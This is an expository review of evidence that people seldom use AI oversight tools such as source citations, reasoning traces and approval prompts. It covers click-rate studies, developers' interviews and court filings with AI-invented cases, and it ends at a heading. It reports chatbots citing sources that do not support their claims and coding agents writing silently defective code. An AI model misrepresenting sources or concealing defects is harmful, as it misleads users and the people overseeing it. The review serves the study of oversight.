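# Oversight tools that people do not use: evidence, causes and remedies

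## What it means for an oversight tool to go unused

AI systems usually come with tools that let a person check them, such as links to sources, a display of the system's reasoning, or a request for permission before a risky step. These tools help only if somebody uses them. For example, a student asks a chatbot why leaves change colour in autumn and gets four paragraphs with ten citations. The student finds the answer sensible and closes the window without opening any of the sources. One paragraph may have been wrong, and its source would have shown the error.

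The student is hypothetical, but answers like that one are common. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions in July 2025. The version of Claude they tested always returned exactly ten references, and ChatGPT averaged 9.5. They also had twelve undergraduates use the nine systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. Hovering and clicking rates stayed below 25% on every system, while the students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

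### Overseers and what they have to work with

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce the risk of harm. The overseer is the person who is supposed to do this. In a hospital, it might be a senior radiologist who audits AI-assisted diagnoses, a developer who watches for declining accuracy over months, or a compliance officer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise describes overseers as domain experts or people trained to spot AI failures.

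The student fits neither description. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight requires explicit assignment and training, and by that standard the student is not overseeing anything. But chatbot vendors tell users to check important information, and agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction) stop to ask users for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these practices blur the line between user and overseer. A wider definition suits most AI products better, in which an overseer is anyone the design relies on to catch errors, whether or not they were appointed.

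An oversight affordance is a feature of a system that lets a person inspect, question or stop what the system does. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined "affordance" in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal, whether or not the animal uses it. A citation is therefore still an affordance even if nobody opens it.

Five oversight tools recur across AI products. A source citation links a statement in the output to a document that should support it, so that the reader can compare the two. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the written steps that a model or agent shows on the way to its answer or action. It can mislead because the steps do not always match what drove the action. A confidence display is a number, label or phrase that tells the user how likely the output is to be right. An audit log is a stored record of what a system did and who authorised it, kept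 for later review. An approval prompt asks a person to permit a specific action, such as deleting a file, before the system carries it out. Only the approval prompt holds up the work until the person does something, so neglecting it looks different from neglecting the other four.

### From an available check to a stopped error

For any of these to stop an error, several things have to go right in turn. The affordance has to be available in that case (call the probability *a*): the answer carries a citation, or the log exists and the overseer has permission to open it. The overseer has to use it (*u*). Use has to reveal the error (*d*, for detection), which it won't if the cited page contains the same mistake or if the reader lacks the knowledge to notice a mismatch. And the overseer has to respond in time (*r*), before the agent has deleted the files or the student has handed in the essay.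 Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went right, so they multiply:

chance of stopping an error = *a* × *u* × *d* × *r*

The result is the catch rate, the share of errors that the overseer notices and stops. The figures below are made up for illustration and describe 1,000 wrong answers from a chatbot that cites its sources.

| Case | *a* | *u* | *d* | *r* | Errors stopped per 1,000 |
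|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Citations that always reveal the error | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 14 |
| Same citations, more people look | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 144 |

Doubling *d* doubles the result, as doubling any factor would, but *d* is then at its maximum, while *u* could still rise fiftyfold. With *u* at 0.02, improving the other three factors cannot stop more than 20 errors in 1,000. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Those conditions correspond to *d* and *r*. Whether the overseer looks at all falls under "human factors", such as motivation, which they treat separately.

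The formula covers one affordance at a time. People also catch errors from their own knowledge, and a system with several affordances gives them more chances to catch them. The extra affordances help less when the same person, in a hurry, ignores them all.

One laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes close to measuring the whole chain. Its 36 participating programmers each had six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a silent defect, meaning one that the supplied tests did not catch. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

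The researchers had usable results for 71 of these silent-defect tasks. Every participant had the means to check, so *a* was 1. In 65 tasks the programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory tests (*u* = 0.92). In 30 of those 65 the programmer recognised the defect (*d* = 0.46), and in 26 of the 30 the programmer fixed it (*r* = 0.87). The product of the four values is 26 of 71, or 37%. Programmers fixed two more defects by other routes. Detection was the step that failed most often. Many of the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code, and in five cases the programmer produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

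So the weak link differs between settings, and a high *u* guarantees little. The 0.92 is also probably too high for everyday work, because the participants were in a laboratory, wearing eye-tracking glasses, and had been told that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed twelve other regular AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

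### Four forms of disuse

Disuse is the failure to consult an available oversight tool when doing so could have changed the outcome. Consulting a tool means taking in what it offers, so opening it without taking that in also counts as disuse.

In the simplest case, like the student's, people never open the tool. They don't click the citations, expand the trace or request the log.

An overseer may also answer an approval prompt without reading it, because the system requires a reply and "yes" is the quickest one. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the system's records, these approvals look the same as careful ones. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) similarly warns that in safety-critical work, a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the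 accepted item is correct.

A tool can also go unused when the overseer sees its output but gives it no weight, as when a user reads "low confidence" beside an answer and proceeds as if the label were absent. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. The students saw an automated detector's verdict after giving their own. They then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine a small reward. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

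Finally, somebody can switch the affordance off. A developer who tires of prompts sets the agent to approve its own actions, or an administrator stops logging to save storage. That one decision removes every later opportunity to use the tool, and *a* drops to zero. A rate calculated over the prompts that appeared on screen can also look better than it should, because it leaves out everyone who turned prompts off.

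### Neighbouring ideas

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied automation in fields such as aviation, used "disuse" to mean making too little use of automation, for instance by ignoring a warning system. They called over-reliance "misuse". These terms can be confusing when applied to AI oversight, where the neglected object is the tool for checking the automation. A user who trusts a chatbot too much and never opens its citations is misusing the chatbot, in their sense, and disusing the citations.

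Dzindolet and colleagues' way of measuring disuse also suits oversight tools. In another version of the soldier experiment, where students saw the detector's verdict before answering, the researchers measured misuse as the students' error rate on photographs the detector got wrong (0.27) and disuse as their error rate on photographs it got right (0.13). Following the detector could have prevented a mistake only on the photographs it got right, so this measure of disuse has the same restriction as "could have changed the outcome".

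Automation bias is a person's tendency to let an automated cue replace their own search for information, as the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it when they coined the term. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the EU's AI Act, which describes it as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Overreliance occurs when someone follows the output more than its accuracy warrants. Either can lead to disuse or accompany it, but overreliance and disuse can also occur separately. A reader may open all ten citations, skim them and still accept a wrong answer, which is overreliance even though the reader used the citations. If another reader distrusts AI, ignores the citations and rejects a correct answer that the citations would have confirmed, that is disuse without overreliance.

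Selective checking is harder to separate from disuse. The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. This is reasonable in principle because checking takes time and effort, and a sensible overseer checks the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors and the overseer checks 100. A random 100 would include about 5 of the 50 errors, while the riskiest-looking 100 might include 30. The use rate, meaning the share of opportunities to check that the overseer takes, is 10% either way, but *u* in the formula, which concerns only the outputs with errors, rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The 20 errors that the selective overseer leaves unchecked still count as disuse if checking would have exposed them, but this does not imply negligence,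 since the policy may well be worthwhile despite them.

An oversight tool is disused when people don't use it in situations where it would help. A fire extinguisher that hangs on a wall for ten years without a fire has not been neglected, because there was never an occasion to use it. Disuse would be people running past the extinguisher during a fire that they could safely have put out. A stop button on an AI agent that nobody presses for a year may likewise be serving its purpose, so its use should be measured against the number of times that pressing it would have prevented harm.

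Leaving citations and reasoning traces unused is harder to excuse than leaving a fire extinguisher unused. A fire is easy to notice, but a wrong answer can look just like a right one, so an overseer who opens the citations only when something seems wrong may miss errors. The stop button also depends on somebody first noticing that the agent has gone wrong, often by using another oversight tool.

### How researchers measure use

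Logs of clicks, approvals and page visits are easy to collect, cover large numbers of people and do not depend on memory. But they record only actions, so researchers have to infer what people were thinking. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that mouse movements are an incomplete proxy for attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that logged activity can even be misleading. Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, against 43% for those who missed it), possibly because they were reading. Those who fixed it also took longer overall. Logs of a single feature, such as approval clicks, also miss most oversight that happens elsewhere. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that they set limits before the agent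 started and planned the work with it, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result.

Self-reports can capture things that logs cannot, including whether a person skipped a check on purpose, but their reliability depends on the question. In the programming study, confidence ratings were close to useless as a warning, since 34 of the 43 missed defects with a valid rating (79%) came with a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who caught one defect and missed another generally rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. Research on screen time has also found that accuracy varies. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports fell within 5% of the logged time. In *Examining measurement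 discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a study of 495 adolescents, reported and logged social media use did not differ significantly when both covered the same three weeks, though estimates for the past year did diverge. Asking someone how many citations they opened today will probably get a more accurate answer than asking how often they check sources.

Eye tracking is better evidence of attention than a click because it shows where a person looked, but people can look at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, researchers asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of them did not see it, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that eye tracking showed 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Gaze data was also largely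 inconclusive in the programming study. Across all participants, fewer fixations per minute went with success, but among people who caught one defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed.

Planted errors are faults that researchers or employers put harmlessly into the work. They measure the catch rate directly, because whoever planted them knows what the overseer ought to find. The result depends heavily on which faults they choose. Across the tasks in the programming study, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. People also change their behaviour once they suspect a test. After participants saw how their first three solutions had fared, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, and one participant reported checking more thoroughly because there might be "a trap in the questions". Practice may account for some of the rise. Logs are better for estimating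 *u* alone, provided that people who click actually look. Planted errors have no real substitute for finding out whether looking does any good.

### The choice of denominator

A use rate also depends on what counts as one opportunity. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers the web browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results, and about 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on a source it cited. Those percentages imply about 16,400 visits to pages with an overview and 164 clicks. The same 164 clicks are about 0.2% of all the search page visits, and about 0.3% of the cited links, assuming three links per overview, the most that the researchers counted.

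| One opportunity is | Approximate total | Use rate |
|---|---|---|
| A link on the screen | 49,000 | 0.3% |
| A visit to a page with an overview | 16,400 | 1% |
| A person who searched during the month | 647 | 25% at most |

The last figure is an upper limit, which the group would reach only if every click came from a different person. If a few people made most of the clicks, the true figure could be 5% or less. Chapekis and colleagues counted a click only when the cited page was the next one the person visited. They also collected the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

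For the chain, use is most naturally counted by visit or by answer, because errors occur in answers and opening one well-chosen link may be enough to expose one. Counting by link makes use look low when answers cite many sources. If every answer had ten links, a student who opened only the most relevant one each time would score 10% per link and 100% per answer. Counting by person overstates use, since one click in a month is enough to make someone a user of citations.

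## How often people open source citations

Google's AI Overviews provide the best evidence of what people do with citations, because researchers could follow ordinary people through their own searches. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did this and found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

Some of the counting rules push the 1% figure up and others push it down. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* explains that when a link appeared both in the overview and among the ordinary results, a click on it counted towards the overview. But clicks on any cited link after the third weren't counted, and a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Correcting for these effects is unlikely to raise the figure from 1% to 20%.

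People also used the rest of the page less when they saw an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one, and they ended their browsing session on 26% and 16% of those visits, respectively. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But the study did not assign overviews at random, and the researchers do not claim that overviews caused the differences.

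Evidence about chatbots is thinner. *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* (Goodwin) describes a leaked OpenAI file on one publisher. In the file, a top-performing page had 610,775 link displays and 4,238 clicks, a rate of 0.69%. Links in the sidebar and citation areas had higher click rates, at 6–10%. The source is weak because the file surfaced in a LinkedIn post by the co-founder of a company that sells content-production software, and the article reports no confirmation from OpenAI. The rates are also calculated per link displayed, which makes usage look low.

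*Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* (Goodwin), a small trade study, reports on screen recordings of 70 American searchers who each completed eight set queries, six of which produced an overview. A citation was clicked by 19% of the mobile users and 7.4% of the desktop users, which works out to eight of the 42 people on phones and two of the 27 on desktops. If each of the ten clicked once, they made 10 clicks in 414 views of an overview, or 2.4%, which is not far from Pew's figure.

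### Wikipedia before chatbots

Even before AI answers arrived, people rarely opened references. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) tracked how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in March and April 2019, excluding anyone who edited. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views, with rates of 0.56% on desktops and 0.13% on mobile devices. Resting the cursor on a footnote number for more than a second, which displays the reference, was more common, at 1.4%. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% received no clicks during the study.

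Pew measured clicks per page visit, which is close to the unit used for Wikipedia, so the sources in AI Overviews seem to get about three times as many clicks per visit as Wikipedia's references. The comparison is rough because Wikipedia puts its links at the foot of articles that may be very long, whereas the median overview in Pew's data was 67 words long and had its sources beside it on a desktop screen. Still, it is evidence against the idea that AI answers ruined a healthy habit of checking sources.

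These clicks were also probably not all attempts to check a claim. Piccardi and colleagues matched long and short articles on topic, popularity and number of references, and found a click rate of 0.68% on the short ones and 0.27% on the long ones. Low-quality articles also drew more clicks than high-quality ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that readers follow references mostly when the article lacks the information they came for. If people use AI Overviews the same way, some of Pew's 1% wanted to read more and did not particularly doubt the summary.

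A low rate of opening citations is less of a problem for Wikipedia than for chatbots. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports more than 14 million reference clicks in one month, and a reader who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone, whereas a chatbot usually writes its answer for one person.

### When the task calls for checking

Participants in experiments use citations more. Ouyang and Narechania asked twelve undergraduates to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether these are percentages of references or of answers, and the sample is too small for the exact values to be reliable.

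Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a larger experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when participants hovered over it. The researchers counted hovering as a check, which is generous because an address doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. Even so, participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%).

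People can open citations more often when they need the sources for their own work. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with an AI assistant that showed each of them about 26 citations. In the version that hid source details behind small badges, participants clicked a badge four times on average, which covers at most about 15% of the citations. Again, a click only revealed more about the source.

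| Setting | One opportunity | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2019 (Piccardi and colleagues) | A page view | Clicking a reference | 0.29% |
| ChatGPT, leaked file (Goodwin) | A link on the screen | Clicking it | 0.69% |
| Google AI Overviews, 2025 (Chapekis and colleagues) | A visit to a page with an overview | Going next to a cited page | 1% |
| Chatbot experiment (Ding and colleagues) | An answer with citations | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% |
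| Students judging ChatGPT (Ouyang and Narechania) | Not stated | Clicking a reference | 12% |
| Essay writing (*Seeing to Think?*) | A citation on the screen | Clicking a badge for details | 15% at most |

The three lowest rates come from people using a product for their own purposes. The other three come from people who knew they were in a study, and two of them measure something easier than opening the source.

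### What people say they do

Survey figures are much higher. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed six countries and found that about a third of people who see AI answers in search say they always or often click the source links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes, from the publishers' side, an Ipsos study of the UK that asked about links to media sites. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one such link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. Publishers commissioned the study because they are losing visitors to AI answers, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how often people click.

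Nearly everyone says they check AI responses in some way, at least sometimes. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its responses, and 14 said they always did. Reviewing the sources that the AI provided was among the most common methods.

Surveys and logs differ partly because surveys measure the share of people who check citations, not the share of answers they check. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked under 10% of the answers. The 83 people who ever checked did so for an average of 2.3 answers out of about ten, yet all of them could truthfully have told a survey that they sometimes check citations.

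That cannot account for the whole gap. If "often" means at least half the time, and a third of people opened a source on half their visits, the rate across all visits would be about 17% even if nobody else ever clicked. Pew found 1%. The surveys covered different countries and products, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap. Memory is a likelier explanation, because people remember an afternoon spent following up sources on a medical question better than forty quick searches in the same week. "Often" also has no fixed meaning, and most people know that checking is the respectable answer. The Ipsos question also asked what people would do, and making a prediction takes no effort. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that she clicks on sources but probably would not if she were in a rush.

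### How often the source fails to support the claim

Leaving citations unopened would do little harm if they were nearly always sound. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another for expert help, and put them to ten models that search the web before answering. They then downloaded the cited pages where they could and had another model, GPT-4o mini, compare each page with the sentence that cited it.

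Of the 761,495 citations that could be evaluated, 30.6% misrepresented the source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. Few of the failures were subtle, since most citations were either fully supported or had no basis in the page at all. The rate of unsuitable sources, such as a personal blog cited for a medical claim, was measured separately and was 27.1%. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed or would not open, so a reader who clicked could not have checked them.

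The more citations a response has, the more likely it is to contain a bad one. Claude Sonnet misrepresented the source in 13.1% of its citations, but it gave almost 13 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses misrepresented at least one source. Across the ten models, 71% to 96% of responses had at least one flawed citation when the count also included unsuitable sources and pages whose purpose didn't match the question, such as a sales page cited for a factual query. A reader who opens a single link may well miss the flawed citation.

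These figures call for some caution. The researchers deliberately chose subjects where expertise matters and companies have something to sell, so results may be better for everyday questions. They evaluated only the pages they could download and used a single model as the judge, although its verdicts agreed well with human annotators' verdicts on a sample. The models tested, including GPT-5, are no longer the newest.

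A claim can be true even though its citation does not support it. Seo and colleagues describe a question about vitamin A in fish oil on which all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, with failure rates of 80–100%. A reader who opened the blogs would have found missing support but not a wrong answer. The 30.6% figure therefore measures how often a check would reveal a bad citation. A check would probably reveal a false claim less often.

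### Citations reassure people who do not open them

Citations can affect readers who never look at them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, with reference links for some people and without them for others. The links raised trust on average, and they raised it just as much when the researchers used broken or invented references. When analysed separately, only three of the nine subjects showed a statistically significant effect: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs.

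Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, and that one citation raised it as much as five. Unlike Li and Aral, they found that participants trusted answers with random citations, taken from other people's questions, less than answers with relevant ones. Since participants could see a citation's address only by hovering over its number, the difference presumably came from the minority who looked. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

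People can click on a citation out of suspicion or interest, and the two experiments found opposite relationships between trust and clicking. In Ding and colleagues' data, people who checked citations trusted the answers less, which could mean that doubt leads people to check or that checking creates doubt. In Li and Aral's data, people who trusted the AI more clicked more and spent less time evaluating what they saw.

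If people trust an answer more because it has ten links, but hardly anyone opens them, then adding citations could weaken oversight by making people more likely to accept errors. Neither experiment shows that this happens in everyday use, because both measured trust through ratings. But a designer who adds citations as a safeguard cannot assume that unopened ones are harmless.

### Other ways to check, and questions not worth checking

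People can verify an answer without clicking a citation, by searching again, asking a friend or relying on what they already know. In Warren and colleagues' survey, looking for more information online was also among the most common methods. In Pew's logs, after people visited a page with an overview, 1% of their next steps led to a cited source, 8% to an ordinary result and 26% to the end of the session. In the remaining 65% or so, they searched Google again or went to some other site. Some of those steps may have been checks, so the 1% is a fair measure of how much people use the citations but not of how much they verify answers.

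Other ways of checking a chatbot's answers may not work as well as people hope. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice trivia questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they opened. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching was not.

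Many questions, such as a film's running time, also do not merit a check. A low use rate may therefore reflect sensible selection, but Pew's data cannot show whether it does, because the researchers did not grade the overviews for accuracy. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people select sensibly. Some participants always checked and others never did, and the decision depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. However, trivia questions worth ten pence each give people little reason to be selective, and 39% of Warren and colleagues' respondents said that high stakes prompt them to double-check.

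### Lawyers and invented cases

Neither defence helps a lawyer much. Lawyers have a professional duty to make sure that the cases they cite to a court exist, and anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes. A check is almost certain to detect a wholly invented case, so when one reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the ruling: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that involve AI-fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by 23 November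 2026.

Most of the people in these cases were representing themselves and had no professional training. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of the UK incidents he has collected to such litigants and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The cases also involve senior lawyers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited a non-existent case. The newspaper understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

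The 2,334 cases in the database cannot show how often lawyers fail to check citations. A case enters the database only if an AI system invents something, the filer misses it, somebody else notices and a court mentions it in a decision. Lawyers who check and delete the fake do not appear, and neither do lawyers who skip the check and are lucky. For example, if AI invents a case in 100 of 1,000 briefs and 90% of the lawyers check, ten fakes reach the court. Ten also reach the court if AI invents a case in only ten of the briefs and nobody checks.

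The recent trend is ambiguous for the same reason. Robert reports that the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools, in which case lawyers may be checking no more than before. He also thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", which is reasonable given how widely lawyers now use AI. The count is also incomplete. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published an analysis of the American lawyers in the database, and its author saw new cases arrive during the writing and warned readers not to treat the sample as comprehensive.

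Some courts now explicitly require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new American rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking accuracy is harder than checking existence, because it means reading the case. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the other side's brief. The next day, opposing counsel admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases unchanged.

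## How often people read displayed reasoning

Readers can check a citation against its source, but they can't check a reasoning trace this way because the model wrote both the trace and the answer. The trace can still expose a mistake. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how much paint a room needs, the answer might give only a number of tins, while the trace shows that the model assumed a ceiling height of two metres. Anyone who read the trace could spot the assumption and correct it.

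The number of people who would read displayed reasoning is unknown. No AI company appears to have published data on how often its users open the reasoning panel, so the evidence comes from interviews, a few small studies and a remark by one product's developer.

### How the reasoning reaches users

People often see a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the raw text. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) compared seven AI providers as of March 2026. The user interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI displayed summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed the raw text. Providers that use summaries reword the reasoning to try to make it easier to understand and less likely to leak sensitive material.

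Developers who build on a model do not necessarily see more of its reasoning than other users do. Chen and colleagues list Anthropic as giving developers the raw reasoning. But in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding an encrypted signature with no text in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to McCanna, Anthropic's documentation says that developers receive a summary unless they have an enterprise agreement.

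Some products also collapse the reasoning. The code editor Cursor hides it behind a line that reads "Thought for X seconds". In a bug report titled *Show o3 thinking*, a user complained that clicking this line revealed nothing when the model was OpenAI's o3. The user wanted the reasoning because it showed when a model started to go wrong. *ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising reasoning traces, describes current interfaces as often either dumping the reasoning on the reader or hiding it.

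A 2026 change to Claude Code hid the reasoning unless users opted to see it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on Hacker News (as bcherny) that "most people don't look at it" and that leaving out the summaries makes the tool respond faster. He gave no figure, but his remark is the closest thing to a company statement on how often people read traces. The change may also keep readership low, since someone who has never seen the reasoning is unlikely to look for the setting that shows it.

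OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the share of free users who use reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that time, no more than about 7% of free users could have opened a reasoning panel on a typical day. Altman's figures do not cover how many of them did.

### What experienced developers do instead

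Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 16 of whom used agents several times a week or more. The developers rarely watched an agent work, although developers ought to be among the people most likely to read traces, because they understand the technology and are responsible for the code. Most never proactively looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed problems from other signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

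The researchers suspect that the small size of the tasks explains this. The developers had split their work into pieces that the agent finished quickly, so they could wait and inspect the result. They may also have had less reason to watch for errors because they could do little to correct them midway. One developer said that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when redirected, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

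The developers put more effort into reviewing finished work, but Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts they took. One was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it did. A developer who worked this way objected to anything unwelcome in the plan and did not care what the agent did between the plan and the finished work. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows its plan.

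Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all. The tests supplied in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fell short of that standard, because they caught none of the silent defects.

Developers also took the shortcut of skimming the agent's output, its stated reasons and its summary of changes, assuming that anything seriously wrong would stand out. Some asked for new material to skim, such as a diagram of how data moved through the program.

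Finally, developers trusted the agent when they lacked the expertise to judge its work. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying of these shortcuts, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake on their own.

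Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, and people can skip the trace and still oversee the work. One developer on a large shared system read and approved every line of code, so the trace may have added little.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Most of the developers came from one company, Microsoft, and they generally had generous budgets and early access to new features. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who delegate longer tasks might read more, because they have more time to watch and more to lose if a run goes wrong. The study relies on what developers said in interviews. It has no logs to confirm their accounts and gives no exact count for "most".

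A survey by Chen and colleagues suggests the opposite. Of nine participants, six said they sometimes reviewed the models' reasoning and two said they often did. But the researchers deliberately recruited people with extensive experience of reasoning models, and five of the nine did research on AI or human-computer interaction. "Sometimes" is also as vague here as in the surveys about citations.

### Optional explanations in a security tool

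Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, tested a plugin that explains security warnings to programmers. A conventional scanner finds the suspected weakness, and a language model then explains it. The plugin's logs show what programmers did when further explanation was one click away. The explanation covers the scanner's warning rather than the model's own thinking, so it is not a reasoning trace, but users face a similar choice between accepting a short account and opening a longer one.

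In the newer version of the plugin, each warning came with a one-sentence summary and short sections on what was wrong, why it mattered, where it was and how to fix it. Participants could also click a button to open a "deep dive", which appeared without a wait because the researchers had generated all the explanations in advance. Of the 16 participants with usable logs for this version, six opened a deep dive, 12 times in total. If these 16 worked at the average pace of the whole group, they got through about 40 warnings and opened the deep dive for at most 30% of them.

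Johnson and colleagues conclude that the short version was enough to deal with most warnings. The participants' accuracy casts some doubt on this. With this version, they correctly judged whether a warning was genuine 53% of the time on average, counting "unsure" as wrong. Many evidently needed more than the short version, though whether the deep dive would have helped is unknown.

The same people were far more willing to open smaller explanations. When a warning involved data passing through several points in the program, the plugin offered a note on each point, and 12 of the 16 participants opened these notes a total of 134 times. Eleven of them jumped from a point to the corresponding line of code, 106 times in total. Each note was short, concerned one specific line and led directly to code the programmer could inspect. A long general account had none of these advantages, and a typical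 reasoning trace also lacks them.

### Whether reading helps people find errors

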